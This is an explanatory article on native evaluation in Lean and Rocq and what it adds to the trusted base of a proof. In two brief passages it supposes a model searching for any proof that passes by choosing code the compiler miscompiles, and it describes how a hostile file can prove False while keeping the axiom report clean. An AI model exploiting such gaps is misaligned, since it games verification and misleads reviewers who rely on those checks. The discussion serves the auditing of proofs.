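# Native evaluation in proof assistants: what Lean's native_decide and Rocq's vm_compute and native_compute add to the trusted base

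## Proof checking by computation and what has to be trusted

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking mathematics in a formal language. The user writes definitions, theorems and proofs, and the program accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from the rules of its logic. N. G. de Bruijn's team built the first such system, Automath, in the 1960s. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two of the main ones today, and people use them to verify software and hardware as well as mathematics.

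A proof assistant can prove some theorems by running a program, for example to show that a large number is prime or that none of several thousand cases yields a counterexample. How much a reader has to trust depends on how the program is run. The proof assistant can do the calculation in the small component that checks every other proof, but this is slow. Native evaluation is faster because it runs the program with a compiler or a virtual machine, and the proof assistant accepts the result without checking it. A bug in the compiler or virtual machine can then lead the proof assistant to accept a false statement as a theorem.

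### Proof terms and the kernel

In Lean and Rocq, a proposition is a type, in the programming sense, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, called a proof term. For instance, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the pair in the opposite order. Checking the proof means checking that the function has the type given by the proposition, much as a compiler checks that a function declared to return an integer does so.

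The kernel is the part of the system that makes this check. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write a kernel, lists its components: a representation of expressions and declarations, procedures for finding an expression's type and comparing two expressions, rules for admitting new data types, and optional support for number and text literals.

Users rarely write large proof terms by hand. They write tactics, commands such as "do induction on n" or "simplify", which build the term. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, point out that Coq's tactics can work in any way, even by calling outside programs, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A faulty tactic, a faulty editor, or a language model that writes the whole proof can waste the user's time, but none of them can get a bad proof term past a correct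 kernel. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, explains that the last checker has to be simple because, if every tool needed another complicated tool to check it, the regress would never end.

The trusted base is all the code and assumptions that must be correct before anyone should believe an accepted proof. For an ordinary Lean or Rocq proof, it contains the logic, any axioms the proof uses, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, and the operating system and hardware. The reader must also check that the formal statement means what it appears to mean. According to Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, confirming that the Coq file proves the right theorem requires reading about 30 lines of topological definitions and 200 lines on the real numbers, while the other 60,000 or so lines need no review.

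Kernels have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that Coq averages one critical bug a year, and Wiedijk (2014), in *Computational set theory*, called the Coq kernel "huge", close in size to the whole of Mizar, another proof assistant. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a Lean kernel in Lean and proved parts of it correct. The work exposed a soundness bug, since fixed. But a kernel's task is fixed, and other people can write a second kernel to do it. Lean can export its proof terms for an independent checker such as nanoda, which is written in Rust. The Lean reference manual now lists four additional kernels that ship with the official one. It also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, because code that runs while Lean builds a file can interfere with more than the proof term.

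### Conversion

Type checking constantly requires the kernel to decide whether two expressions are the same, and it may compute to do so. In a logic that allows only deduction, a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 has to use the axioms for addition. Grégoire, Théry and Werner's *A computational approach to Pocklington certificates in type theory* gives this proof as the chain 4 = 4, so 0 + 4 = 4, so 1 + 3 = 4, so 2 + 2 = 4. With larger numbers, the chain soon becomes unreasonably long.

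Lean and Rocq avoid the chain because addition is a program in their logics. It can be defined by two clauses: 0 + m is m, and (n + 1) + m is (n + m) + 1. Running the clauses on 2 + 2 gives (1 + 2) + 1, then ((0 + 2) + 1) + 1, then (2 + 1) + 1, which is 4. Both sides of the equation are now the same expression, so the proof that 4 = 4 also proves that 2 + 2 = 4.

Conversion is this test of whether two expressions compute to the same thing. The logic has a rule that puts it to work:

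> If Γ ⊢ p : A and A =c B, then Γ ⊢ p : B.

Here Γ is the list of current assumptions, "p : A" means that p is a proof of A, and "=c" means that the two propositions are convertible. The same p appears on both sides of the rule, so no trace of the calculation enters the proof term. A long computation therefore makes a proof slower to check but no bigger. The kernel repeats the computation whenever it checks the proof, using a few kinds of step, chiefly replacing a name by its definition, substituting an argument into a function, and picking the branch of a case distinction that applies.

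A language that can sit inside a logic like this has to be austere. Gonthier lists what Coq's designers left out: side effects, exceptions, unbounded loops, floating-point numbers, machine integers, and with them constant-time arrays. Each would have let the meaning of an expression depend on when or where it ran. (Lean's kernel makes one practical exception to pure rule-following. When it meets addition, multiplication, division and a few other operations on explicit natural numbers, it calls an ordinary large-number library, which thereby joins the trusted base.)

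### Proof by running a program

Conversion becomes much more useful once the program in question decides something. Computational reflection is the technique of proving a statement P(x) in this way, and it needs three things:

1. a Boolean checker c, which is a program in the logic's own language that takes x and returns true or false;
2. a soundness theorem, which the user proves once: for every x, if c(x) = true, then P(x);
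3. an evaluation of c(x), for the particular x at hand, that comes out true.

Suppose the goal is to prove that 1,000,003 is prime. Let test(n) try every divisor d from 2 upwards for as long as d² ≤ n, and return true if n is at least 2 and no such d divides it. The soundness theorem holds because a composite number always has a divisor no larger than its square root. Since 1,000² is below 1,000,003 and 1,001² is above it, the program tries the divisors from 2 to 1,000, which makes 999 divisions. The proof term, schematically, is

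```
test_sound 1000003 (refl true)
```

where `refl true` is the standard proof that true = true. The kernel sees that `test_sound 1000003` requires a proof of test(1000003) = true. It has a proof of true = true. By the conversion rule this will do if test(1000003) and true compute to the same thing, so the kernel runs the test, all 999 divisions leave a remainder, and it accepts the proof. A proof without reflection would have to contain 999 separate facts of the form 1,000,003 = 7 × 142,857 + 4.

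If someone tries the same proof term on 1,000,001, which is 101 × 9,901, the test returns false. False is not convertible with true, so the kernel rejects the term. A mistake in the program can't get a false claim accepted either. If its loop always stopped at 1,000, the checker would still give the right answer for 1,000,003, but it would also pass 1,018,081, which is 1,009². The soundness theorem would then be false, so there would be no proof of it to use. If the checker returns false for some primes, it only fails to prove that they are prime.

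*Library Cpdt.Reflection*, a chapter of Adam Chlipala's textbook on Coq, shows the effect on proof terms with a humbler example. The direct proof that 256 is even applies the rule "if n is even, so is n + 2" 128 times over, and Coq prints it as a long nest of brackets. The reflective proof prints as `partialOut (check_even 256)`. (In this variant the program returns an optional proof instead of a Boolean, but the principle is the same.)

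Programs inside the logic cannot inspect the symbols in a proposition, so for goals with variables the user first defines a data type that encodes the goals' syntax and a function that maps each code back to the proposition it stands for. A tactic translates the goal into a code, and the checker works on that code. *MirrorShard* (2013) uses this method to prove equations between nested function applications, so that one lemma and one computation replace a separate proof step for every function symbol the two sides share. Nobody has to trust the tactic, because if it picks the wrong code, that code maps back to a different proposition and the kernel detects the mismatch.

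### Where the trusted base grows

In the primality proof, the checker is a definition, the soundness theorem has its own proof term, and the evaluation uses the same conversion rule as every other proof. Reflection therefore adds nothing to the trusted base as long as the kernel does the evaluation. The base grows when the kernel is too slow and the user switches to a faster evaluator.

People usually want faster evaluation for proofs by reflection, but Grégoire and colleagues measured the effects of the two separately. Trial division is too slow for large numbers (a 44-digit prime would take more than 10²¹ divisions), so they proved a better checker sound in Coq. It verifies a Pocklington certificate, a short list of numbers, including some prime factors of n − 1, that can be used to prove n is prime with a modest amount of arithmetic. An untrusted C program finds the certificate. On a Pentium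 4, they timed an explicit deductive proof and a reflective one, running the reflective proof both with and without Coq's virtual machine, which compiles the checker to bytecode before executing it.

| Prime | Digits | Proof size, deductive | Proof size, reflective | Time, deductive | Time, reflective | Time, reflective with virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234567891 | 10 | 94K | 0.453K | 3.98 s | 1.50 s | 0.50 s |
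| 1111111111111111111 | 19 | 223K | 0.664K | 17.41 s | 16.67 s | 0.66 s |
| (2¹⁴⁸ + 1)/17 | 44 | 1.2M | 0.798K | 350.63 s | 338.12 s | 2.77 s |

For the largest of these primes, reflection made the proof about 1,500 times smaller but saved almost no time. The virtual machine cut the time by a factor of more than 120 without changing the proof. Reflection therefore shrinks proofs without adding to the trusted base, but most of the speed, at least for large inputs, comes from the virtual machine, which does add to it. Grégoire and colleagues hoped that on-the-fly compilation would count as a reasonable trade-off between efficiency and safety.

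The soundness theorem is about c as the logic defines it, and no part of the proof establishes that compiled code for c returns the same answers. If the compiler mistranslates an operation, so that the compiled test returns true where the definition gives false, a correct soundness theorem can lead to a false conclusion. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, using native_decide, Lean's tactic for native evaluation, adds the Lean compiler, the C++ runtime system, the code generator (LLVM by default) and any outside code linked into the program to the trusted base. Rocq's counterparts are vm_compute, which uses the virtual machine, and native_compute, which produces machine code. Monniaux and Boulmé describe both as complex machinery in which people have found a number of critical bugs.

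The kernel is itself compiled, so a compiler was already in the trusted base, but native evaluation requires much more trust in it. For the kernel, the compiler has to handle one fixed program correctly, and every user runs that program every day and others have rewritten it in different languages with different compilers. Native evaluation needs the compiler to be correct on whatever checker the author of a proof writes. That can include code that nobody has run before and, if the author is hostile or is a model searching for anything that passes, code chosen because the compiler compiles it incorrectly.

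### Early reflection and the four-colour theorem

Reflection is older than both Lean and Rocq. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, counts it among the oldest styles of proof automation, and Harrison's *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995) traces the early work. Davis and Schwartz argued in 1979 that a prover should let users add new inference rules after proving them correct. Weyhrauch's FOL system of 1980, perhaps the first to use reflection in practice, let users attach programs to the symbols of the logic. FOL did not check these programs, so a user could attach one that evaluated 1 + 1 to 1.

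In 1981 Boyer and Moore extended their prover so that a user could prove a simplification procedure correct and then have the system install a version compiled in INTERLISP. The compiled code could behave differently from the verified definition, because integers in their logic had no upper limit, while INTERLISP integers silently wrapped round on overflow. Boyer and Moore therefore wrote a special addition function that failed on overflow. Harrison calls their approach careful but informal, and notes that every existing implementation of reflection also went from a verified function to running code without a complete formal justification.

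Harrison doubted that reflection was worth adopting. The main alternative came from Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s prover in which every procedure must build its theorems from a few primitive inference rules. Critics thought this was far too slow for serious work. Harrison replied that nobody had given a convincing example of this, that the slowdown was usually a constant factor, and that only one major prover had put reflection to practical use.

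Coq needed no new rule for reflection, because conversion was part of its logic from the start. *Using reflection to build efficient and certified decision procedures* (Boutin, 1997) dates from this period, as does Coq's `ring` tactic, which proves algebraic identities by running a verified program on encoded polynomials. The large test was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken had proved it in 1976 with programs that went through a billion cases, and some mathematicians remained uneasy about the programs. *Proof by self-checking software* (The Register, April 2005) reported that Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner had a proof that verified its own calculations.

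Part of that proof has to show that each of 633 map fragments is "reducible", meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. Gonthier wrote a Boolean checker, `check_reducible`, and proved that a fragment is reducible whenever the checker returns true. For one fragment, the proof then has two logical steps, where a longhand argument would go through 20 million cases. Coq took an hour to check them. An LCF-style prover might have done the same calculation slower by a constant factor, so this does not quite refute Harrison, but for computations of this size that factor can make the wait impractical. The complete proof took Coq three days. Gonthier followed a 1990s proof by Robertson and colleagues, whose C programs had taken about three hours on the computers of a decade earlier. He expected later releases of Coq to reduce the three days to a few hours.

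## Running a check in Lean: decide, kernel evaluation and native_decide

In the primality example, the user wrote both the checker and its soundness theorem. For many common propositions, such as equations between numbers, Lean's library already supplies both, and the `decide` tactic uses them. Of the tactic's three modes, plain `decide` and `decide +kernel` add nothing to the trusted base. The third, `decide +native`, usually written `native_decide`, adds the compiler and much else.

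Euclid's algorithm makes a convenient test for all three. It finds the greatest common divisor of a and b by replacing the pair (a, b) with (b, a mod b) until the second number is 0. The Lean version below follows the one in Velleman's *Well-founded recursion on Nat* (2026):

```
def mygcd : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | a, 0 => a
  | a, k + 1 => mygcd (k + 1) (a % (k + 1))
termination_by _ b => b
decreasing_by exact Nat.mod_lt _ (Nat.succ_pos _)
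```

Here `%` gives the remainder, and the last line proves that the second argument shrinks at every call, so the function terminates. The statement to prove is `mygcd 6765 10946 = 1`. Its arguments are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, the slowest kind of input for this algorithm, and the calculation takes 20 divisions.

### decide and decide +kernel

Lean attaches a checker to a proposition p through a data type called `Decidable p`. A value of this type is either `isTrue h`, where h is a proof of p, or `isFalse h`, where h is a proof that p is false. A program that returns such a value can't give the wrong answer, because it has to hand over a proof with it. The function `decide` (which shares its name with the tactic) drops the proof and keeps only true or false. A library theorem, `of_decide_eq_true`, then says that p holds whenever `decide p = true`, so one soundness theorem serves every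 decidable proposition. For the example, Lean looks up its program for comparing two natural numbers, and the proof term is, schematically,

```
of_decide_eq_true (refl true)
```

As in the primality proof, the kernel accepts this term only if `decide (mygcd 6765 10946 = 1)` computes to `true`.

Plain `decide` runs the check twice. The first run uses the elaborator's own evaluator (the elaborator is the part of Lean that turns the user's text into proof terms). If the result is `isTrue`, the tactic builds the proof term, and the kernel repeats the evaluation when it checks that term. Users therefore don't have to trust the elaborator's run, but it lets the tactic give a useful error message, such as that the proposition is false or that evaluation stopped at a particular expression.

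With `decide +kernel`, the tactic skips evaluation in the elaborator and leaves it to the kernel. The proof still relies on conversion alone. This mode saves time and can also finish some evaluations where plain `decide` gets stuck, because the elaborator follows transparency settings that prevent it from unfolding certain definitions, while the kernel ignores them. For example, Lean marks functions like `mygcd` as irreducible by default, so plain `decide` cannot unfold `mygcd`. The user can remove the mark or switch to `decide +kernel`.

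### Where evaluation gets stuck

How easily the kernel can evaluate `mygcd` depends on how the function recurses. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* explains that Lean can't allow unrestricted recursion, because a function that called itself forever could serve as a circular proof. The elaborator therefore translates every recursive definition into a form the kernel accepts. If each call works on a piece of the previous input, such as n taken from n + 1 or the tail of a list, the translation uses a recursor, which is the kernel's built-in scheme for working through a data type. The kernel evaluates the result without trouble.

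`mygcd` doesn't fit this pattern because the remainder is smaller than b but isn't a piece of it. Lean instead uses well-founded recursion, in which the translated function recurses over a proof that the shrinking quantity, called the measure, must eventually stop shrinking. The kernel has to evaluate that proof as well to unfold a call. Such proofs are often very large, and evaluation may be very slow or get stuck.

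Lean 4.27 improved kernel evaluation of functions whose measure is a natural number. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, these functions now recurse on "fuel", a counter that starts from the measure. For `mygcd 6765 10946`, the counter starts at 10,946 and each call uses one unit. The kernel unfolds a call only when evaluation reaches it, so it stops after 20 calls without evaluating the remaining fuel. In a reply to Velleman, Robin Arnez reported that older versions failed to evaluate this example and that newer ones do it quickly. With the 5,000th and 5,001st Fibonacci numbers as inputs, which have more than 1,000 digits each, evaluation takes about a second.

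After the change, the general equation `mygcd a (k + 1) = mygcd (k + 1) (a % (k + 1))` no longer holds by computation, because the two sides start with different amounts of fuel. It is still a theorem, and Lean proves it automatically. Functions with other measures, such as the pair of numbers used to prove that the Ackermann function terminates, don't benefit from the change.

The kernel can't evaluate some definitions. If a function is marked `partial`, Lean doesn't require a termination proof, and the kernel treats the function as an opaque constant, a name with a type but no contents. Compiled code can still run the function, so `native_decide` can prove that a partial function returns 7 on input 3, a fact that may have no other proof in Lean. `Classical.choice`, one of Lean's standard axioms, supplies a `Decidable` value for every proposition without a program to compute it. The kernel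 gets stuck on the axiom, and the compiler can't generate code for it, so `native_decide` fails too.

| | `decide` | `decide +kernel` | `native_decide` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | elaborator, then kernel | kernel | compiled code and an interpreter |
| Evidence that the answer is true | conversion | conversion | an axiom |
| `mygcd` example | stops at the irreducible mark | works since Lean 4.27 | works |
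| `partial` functions | stuck | stuck | runs them |
| `Decidable` value from `Classical.choice` | stuck | stuck | no code to run |

Lean's reference manual warns that a `Decidable` program built with proof tactics such as `rw` or `simp` may contain steps that rewrite a type along an equation, and the kernel can get stuck on these steps. The manual recommends `decidable_of_iff`, which builds the program from an existing one for an equivalent proposition.

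### The arithmetic that every kernel run borrows

Even `decide +kernel` relies on some native code, because Lean's kernel calls a large-number library for arithmetic. Lean logically defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 10,946 is zero with the successor operation applied 10,946 times. Computing remainders in that form would be impractically slow, so the kernel stores the number in binary and leaves the basic operations to the library, usually GMP (GNU Multiple Precision). The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* lists addition, subtraction, multiplication, powers, greatest common divisors and comparisons among the operations that both the kernel and the compiler replace this way.

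In the example, the kernel unfolds `mygcd` by its ordinary rules and calls the library for the remainders. Lean's own `Nat.gcd` is on the list, so a proof of `Nat.gcd 6765 10946 = 1` needs only one library call. A private copy of the natural numbers would not get these library calls. In Voss's *Trusting native_decide* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Mario Carneiro said that the kernel would handle such a copy in unary and be extremely slow.

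The reference manual warns that a mismatch between a fast operation and its definition could undermine soundness, and this has already happened. Carneiro told Voss that the list of fast operations had kept growing and that its growth had introduced two soundness bugs. But the list is short, and the author of a proof can't add to it. Independent checkers can also do the arithmetic with a different library, or without one.

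### native_decide up to Lean 4.28

`native_decide` gives the same `Decidable` program to Lean's compiler, which translates the user's new functions into an intermediate language. Lean usually runs this translation with the interpreter behind `#eval`, its command for running an expression, instead of turning it into machine code as the name suggests. When the program calls a library function that Lean ships as machine code, the interpreter runs that code directly. On a 64-bit computer, compiled code keeps natural numbers below 2⁶³ in a single machine word, so `mygcd 6765 10946` takes 20 machine divisions and a little bookkeeping.

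The run yields the Boolean true, and Lean then has to get this fact into a proof. Until version 4.28 it used three declarations, which Lean's *Axioms* and Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, reproduce between them:

```
axiom trustCompiler : True

opaque reduceBool (b : Bool) : Bool :=
  have := trustCompiler
  b

axiom ofReduceBool (a b : Bool) : reduceBool a = b → a = b
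```

Mathematically, `reduceBool` is just the identity function, and `ofReduceBool` states this. The important part was a special rule in the kernel. The `opaque` keyword prevents the kernel from unfolding `reduceBool`, but when the kernel met `reduceBool` applied to a named constant during conversion, it ran the compiled code for that constant and replaced the application with the result.

In Rothgang's *Linter for native_decide* (2025), Kyle Miller, one of Lean's developers, set out how the tactic used the rule. For the example, it generated roughly this:

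```
def auxdef : Bool := decide (mygcd 6765 10946 = 1)

theorem aux : mygcd 6765 10946 = 1 :=
  of_decide_eq_true (ofReduceBool auxdef true rfl)
```

The term `rfl` type-checks only if `reduceBool auxdef` and `true` compute to the same thing. To check this, the kernel ran `auxdef` natively and got `true`. `ofReduceBool` then turned `reduceBool auxdef = true` into `auxdef = true`, and `of_decide_eq_true` turned that into the theorem.

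The axiom `trustCompiler` asserts only that True is true, and it served to mark proofs that use native evaluation. Hanson recalls that Lean originally had only `ofReduceBool` and a counterpart for numbers, and that people could still prove things by native evaluation without Lean detecting it. In the same discussion, Arnez showed that `ofReduceBool` doesn't have to be an axiom. When the kernel evaluates `reduceBool` on a constant that equals true, it returns true, and when the constant equals false, it returns false. Every Boolean is one or the other, so `reduceBool a = a` always holds, and `ofReduceBool` follows. A proof could therefore use native evaluation without mentioning `ofReduceBool`, but it still had to use `reduceBool`. Once the definition of `reduceBool` mentioned `trustCompiler`, the axiom report listed `trustCompiler` for every such proof.

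The counterpart for natural numbers, `ofReduceNat`, seems to have gone unused. Inoue (2025) wrote in *where is `Lean.ofReduceNat` used?* of never having seen it in an axiom report, and Carneiro replied that Lean should drop it.

### One axiom for each computation

In February 2026, Breitner, in *Heads up* (2026), announced a different arrangement, following a proposal numbered RFC 12216. The tactic itself now runs the program. If the answer is true, it adds an axiom that states exactly this result, and the proof term refers to the axiom. If the answer is false, the tactic fails and adds nothing. Lean's documentation describes the function that does the work, `nativeEqTrue`: it takes a Boolean expression e with no free variables, compiles and runs it, and returns an axiom asserting `e = true`. If the user calls the example theorem `fib_coprime`, the result is, schematically,

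```
axiom fib_coprime._native.native_decide.ax_1 :
  decide (mygcd 6765 10946 = 1) = true

theorem fib_coprime : mygcd 6765 10946 = 1 :=
  of_decide_eq_true fib_coprime._native.native_decide.ax_1
```

The change reached users on 27 March 2026 with version 4.29.0, and Lean 4.35.0 removed `trustCompiler` and the machinery around it.

| | Up to Lean 4.28 | Since Lean 4.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the program | the kernel, during conversion | the tactic, before the kernel checks the proof |
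| What the proof term contains | `ofReduceBool auxdef true rfl` | the name of a new axiom |
| What the axiom report shows | the same general axioms for every computation | one named axiom for each computation |
| What an independent checker can do | nothing with the `rfl` step, since it has no Lean compiler | check everything except the axiom, if the user permits it |

The change mainly helps people who read the axiom report. Under the old design, the report was the same whether a theorem relied on one native computation or fifty. Now each computation has its own entry, which includes the names of the theorem and the tactic, and clicking the entry in the editor leads to the line that produced it. The reader can also see what the axiom states. If the statement is true, the theorem is safe even if the compiler has many bugs, and people can test the statement by other means, such as a slow run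 in the kernel or a program in another language.

The kernel is also simpler because it no longer needs any connection to the compiler. Previously, the kernel, a small proof checker, could call the very large compiler during a type check. Anyone who wrote a second kernel had to reproduce that behaviour or reject proofs that relied on it.

But the asserted result has no more support than before, because an axiom is an assumption. Nothing in the proof term shows that the program returned true, or even ran. In one respect the result has less support, since the old kernel ran the program itself while checking the lemma, and the new one accepts the tactic's answer without running it. If the program evaluates to false under the kernel's own rules, such an axiom leads to a proof of False.

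### What has to be correct

For an axiom of this kind to be true, several pieces of software have to agree with the logic:

- the compiler, which translates the definitions;
- the interpreter, which executes the translation;
- the machine code of the library functions, along with the tools that produced it;
- the runtime system, which handles memory, arrays, strings and machine integers;
- GMP, for numbers that don't fit in a machine word;
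- every replacement annotation on a function that the program calls, directly or indirectly.

When a user writes a recursive function, the compiler generates code from the text as written, and the elaborator separately translates the same text into recursors for the kernel. The compiler therefore doesn't start from the definition that the kernel checks. Carneiro pointed out to Voss that Lean doesn't store the common starting point, so a tool that has only the finished files can't confirm that the two versions match.

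The runtime has to handle cases that never arise in the logic. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) reports that, before that version, a compiled program crashed on x86-64 processors if it divided the most negative machine-sized integer by −1. This division has an ordinary answer in the logic, but the processor's division instruction can't represent the true quotient and raises an error. If the program had returned a wrong answer instead of crashing, it could have certified a false statement.

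Lean's three replacement annotations need the most care because they make the compiler use something other than the logical definition.

`extern` replaces a Lean function with one written in C. LeanSearch's *Init.Data.Nat.Gcd* defines the library's `Nat.gcd` by Euclid's algorithm and annotates it with `@[extern "lean_nat_gcd"]`. Theorems about `Nat.gcd` are about Euclid's algorithm, but compiled programs call the C function. No proof shows that the two agree, and Lean could hardly require one, because C code has no meaning inside its logic.

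`implemented_by` replaces a Lean function with another Lean function, which may use unsafe operations that the logic excludes. One example in Lean's documentation is a test for array equality. The logical version compares the elements, but the replacement first checks whether both arrays are the same object in memory and returns true immediately if they are. This is a sensible optimisation, but Lean doesn't check that a replacement agrees with the original, and according to the documentation, an incorrect one can be used to prove False with `native_decide`.

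`csimp` is stricter because it requires a theorem that the two functions are equal. For instance, the library uses it to replace `Nat.repeat`, which applies a function n times, with a version that runs as a simple loop. The replacement affects only code that Lean compiles after the theorem. It is safe as long as the theorem is sound, but Carneiro noted in 2025 that Lean didn't track the axioms behind such theorems. A `csimp` rule proved from a false axiom could therefore change the answer of a natively evaluated program without the axiom appearing in Lean's axiom report.

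Replacements are harmless to ordinary proofs, because the kernel uses the logical definitions whatever the compiler does. They matter for `native_decide`, where they are hard to avoid. For example, `mygcd` has no annotation of its own, but the remainder operation and the comparison with 1 that it uses both have fast replacements.

Anyone can add an annotation in any file, so Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected to the phrase "trusting the compiler" and said that a user of `native_decide` trusts "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". In Voss's discussion, Carneiro said that even the annotations in Lean's core library definitely weren't consistent, citing the input and output functions. Meiburg (2025), in *idea*, suspected that mathematicians who refuse `native_decide` proofs object more to `implemented_by` than to the size of the code, and proposed a mode of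 the tactic without `implemented_by`.

### bv_decide

The `bv_decide` tactic, included in Lean since version 4.12, uses the same machinery. It proves statements about bit vectors (fixed-length strings of bits, such as 64-bit machine words). One such statement is that x + y equals (x xor y) + 2 · (x and y) for all 64-bit x and y. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs, too many to try them all.

`bv_decide` first simplifies the goal by rewriting, which is enough for some goals and needs no native evaluation. If something remains, the tactic negates it and looks for a counterexample by bit-blasting: it replaces x with 64 Boolean variables x₀, …, x₆₃, does the same for y, and expresses each operation as a circuit. Addition, for instance, becomes the carrying procedure that children learn at school, in base two. With c₀ = false, each sum bit s and each carry c satisfy

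> sᵢ = xᵢ ⊕ yᵢ ⊕ cᵢ
>
> cᵢ₊₁ = (xᵢ ∧ yᵢ) ∨ (cᵢ ∧ (xᵢ ⊕ yᵢ))

where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". The tactic then writes the circuit as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of variables and negated variables, of which at least one must hold. If some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, it gives values of x and y that refute the goal. If none does, the goal is true.

A SAT solver, a program specialised in this problem, does the search. Lean ships with one called CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL is large and heavily optimised, but nobody has to trust it, because when it finds no satisfying assignment it writes a certificate in the LRAT format. The certificate lists clauses that follow from earlier ones, each with the numbers of the clauses that justify it, and ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

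Four clauses are enough to see how the check works:

1. a or b
2. not a, or b
3. a, or not b
4. not a, or not b

A certificate might add clause 5, which consists of b alone, and cite clauses 1 and 2. To check this step, the checker sets b to false. Clause 1 then forces a to be true, which makes clause 2 fail, so b must be true. The certificate next adds the empty clause and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes b true, clause 3 then forces a to be true, and clause 4 fails, so no assignment satisfies all the clauses. The checker never has to search because the certificate lists the clauses to use at each step.

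Lean's checker for these certificates is a Lean function with a soundness theorem. The function also repeats the bit-blasting from an encoded copy of the goal, because a valid certificate proves nothing about the goal unless the clauses represent it. `bv_decide` runs all of this natively, and since Lean 4.29 it records the answer in an axiom with `_native.bv_decide` in its name. Kim Morrison, another Lean developer, proposed to Breitner that each axiom carry a note telling users that they don't need to trust the solver but do trust the verification code. More exactly, they trust the compiled execution of that code, because its logical definition has been proved sound.

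In the discussion with Carneiro, Henrik Böving, who develops `bv_decide`, explained that the kernel doesn't run the checker because fast bit-blasting depends on hash tables, which can hold hundreds of thousands of entries, and the kernel's evaluation is far too slow for them. Carneiro suspected that the kernel could handle small certificates and that the tactic used native evaluation more than it had to. Böving replied that users' problems are either solved during simplification or produce circuits with hundreds to millions of nodes, and guessed that a kernel mode would help about 0.1 per cent of users.

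According to Lean's reference manual, `bv_decide` is generally trustworthy and free use of `native_decide` is much less so, although both depend on the compiler, because the code that `bv_decide` runs is "fixed and vetted". Böving made the same case in more detail: the tactic's checker can reach only the replacement annotations in Lean's core library, which people can review. The checker doesn't use the unfaithful input and output functions, so they don't matter here. With `bv_decide`, only the goal and the certificate change from one proof to the next, whereas with `native_decide`, whoever writes the proof chooses the program and can add new annotations.

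This is a good argument about what `bv_decide` does, and Carneiro didn't dispute it. Carneiro objected that a reader couldn't tell from a finished proof whether `bv_decide` had produced it. Under the old design, its proofs had the same `ofReduceBool` entry in the axiom report as other proofs that used native evaluation. Carneiro wrote a short file that redefined the `bv_decide` command and used it to "prove" False, with nothing unusual in the axiom report. Carneiro first suggested giving `bv_decide` a separate axiom. Böving answered that anybody else could use that axiom too, and Carneiro agreed that it would make honest uses easier to track but wouldn't stop an adversary. The names that Lean has generated since 4.29 have the same limitation. Seeing `_native.bv_decide` in the report is good evidence that the reviewed checker ran if the file comes from a careful author, but not if the file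 is hostile, because code that runs while Lean builds the file can declare an axiom with any name.

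## Evaluation in Rocq and Isabelle: how it works and where it has failed

Lean's developers have taken the compiler out of the kernel. Rocq's kernel still contains two fast evaluators, the virtual machine behind `vm_compute` and the compiler behind `native_compute`. It also has a slower one that applies the reduction rules step by step. Both fast evaluators count as native evaluation because they bypass these rules, although only `native_compute` produces machine code. In Rocq, as in Lean, "kernel evaluation" means the step-by-step method.

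### Running a definition as compiled code

Rocq's developers wrote it in OCaml, a functional programming language, and definitions in Rocq's logic look much like OCaml programs. Melquiond (2026), in *Rocq’s Conversion and Reduction Engines*, points out that the two also run by nearly the same rules. Both languages evaluate a function and its arguments, substitute the arguments into the function's body, and pick the right branch of each case distinction, but Rocq takes each step only if it can.

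An evaluator for proofs has to give sensible results for expressions containing variables that have no value, such as x in a theorem about all numbers x. This doesn't arise when running an OCaml program, because every variable has a value before the program uses it. If addition is defined by cases on its first argument, with 0 + m defined as m, then 0 + x reduces to x in one step. But x + 0 doesn't reduce at all, because x isn't written as 0 or as a successor.

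Benjamin Grégoire and Xavier Leroy published a solution in 2002. They compiled definitions to bytecode, instructions for a simulated processor, and ran it on a slightly modified version of OCaml's bytecode interpreter. In the compiled program, an unknown such as x becomes an accumulator, a function that accepts any arguments and stores them. Each case distinction gets an extra branch for accumulators. When the program reaches x + 0, it takes this branch and returns a larger accumulator, which records that the addition is stuck on x. A recursive function also checks that the argument it recurses on begins with a constructor (a basic building block of a data type, such as 0 or "successor of"), because otherwise it might unfold forever.

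The machine leaves its result in memory, and Rocq then has to turn it back into an expression. This is easy for a number but harder for a function, whose compiled form is just a sequence of instructions. Rocq therefore calls the function on a new variable and looks at what comes out. Melquiond's example is the pair (1 + 1, λx. 0 + x), whose second component is the function that takes x to 0 + x:

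1. Evaluation gives (2, λx. 0 + x). The function hasn't changed, because nothing has called it yet.
2. Rocq applies the function to a new symbol y, and 0 + y evaluates to y.
3. Rocq turns this result back into a function, which gives (2, λy. y).

No reduction step applies to the last expression, so it is the normal form of the pair. The method is called normalisation by evaluation.

`native_compute`, which arrived in version 8.5, works the same way but translates the definitions into OCaml and compiles them with OCaml's standard compiler. Most of the translation is direct, with functions becoming functions and constructors becoming constructors. However, OCaml's type system can't express Rocq's types. The developers get round this with `Obj.magic`, which converts a value to any type without a check, as seen in Debian's copy of *nativevalues.ml*, the kernel file that defines the evaluator's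 values. OCaml's type checker therefore won't catch the mistake if the translation confuses two kinds of value.

Machine code also takes time to produce. Rocq compiles each definition to bytecode as soon as the user makes it and stores the bytecode in the library file. It can compile a whole library to machine code at the end of a build, but otherwise it has to run the OCaml compiler when the user calls `native_compute`.

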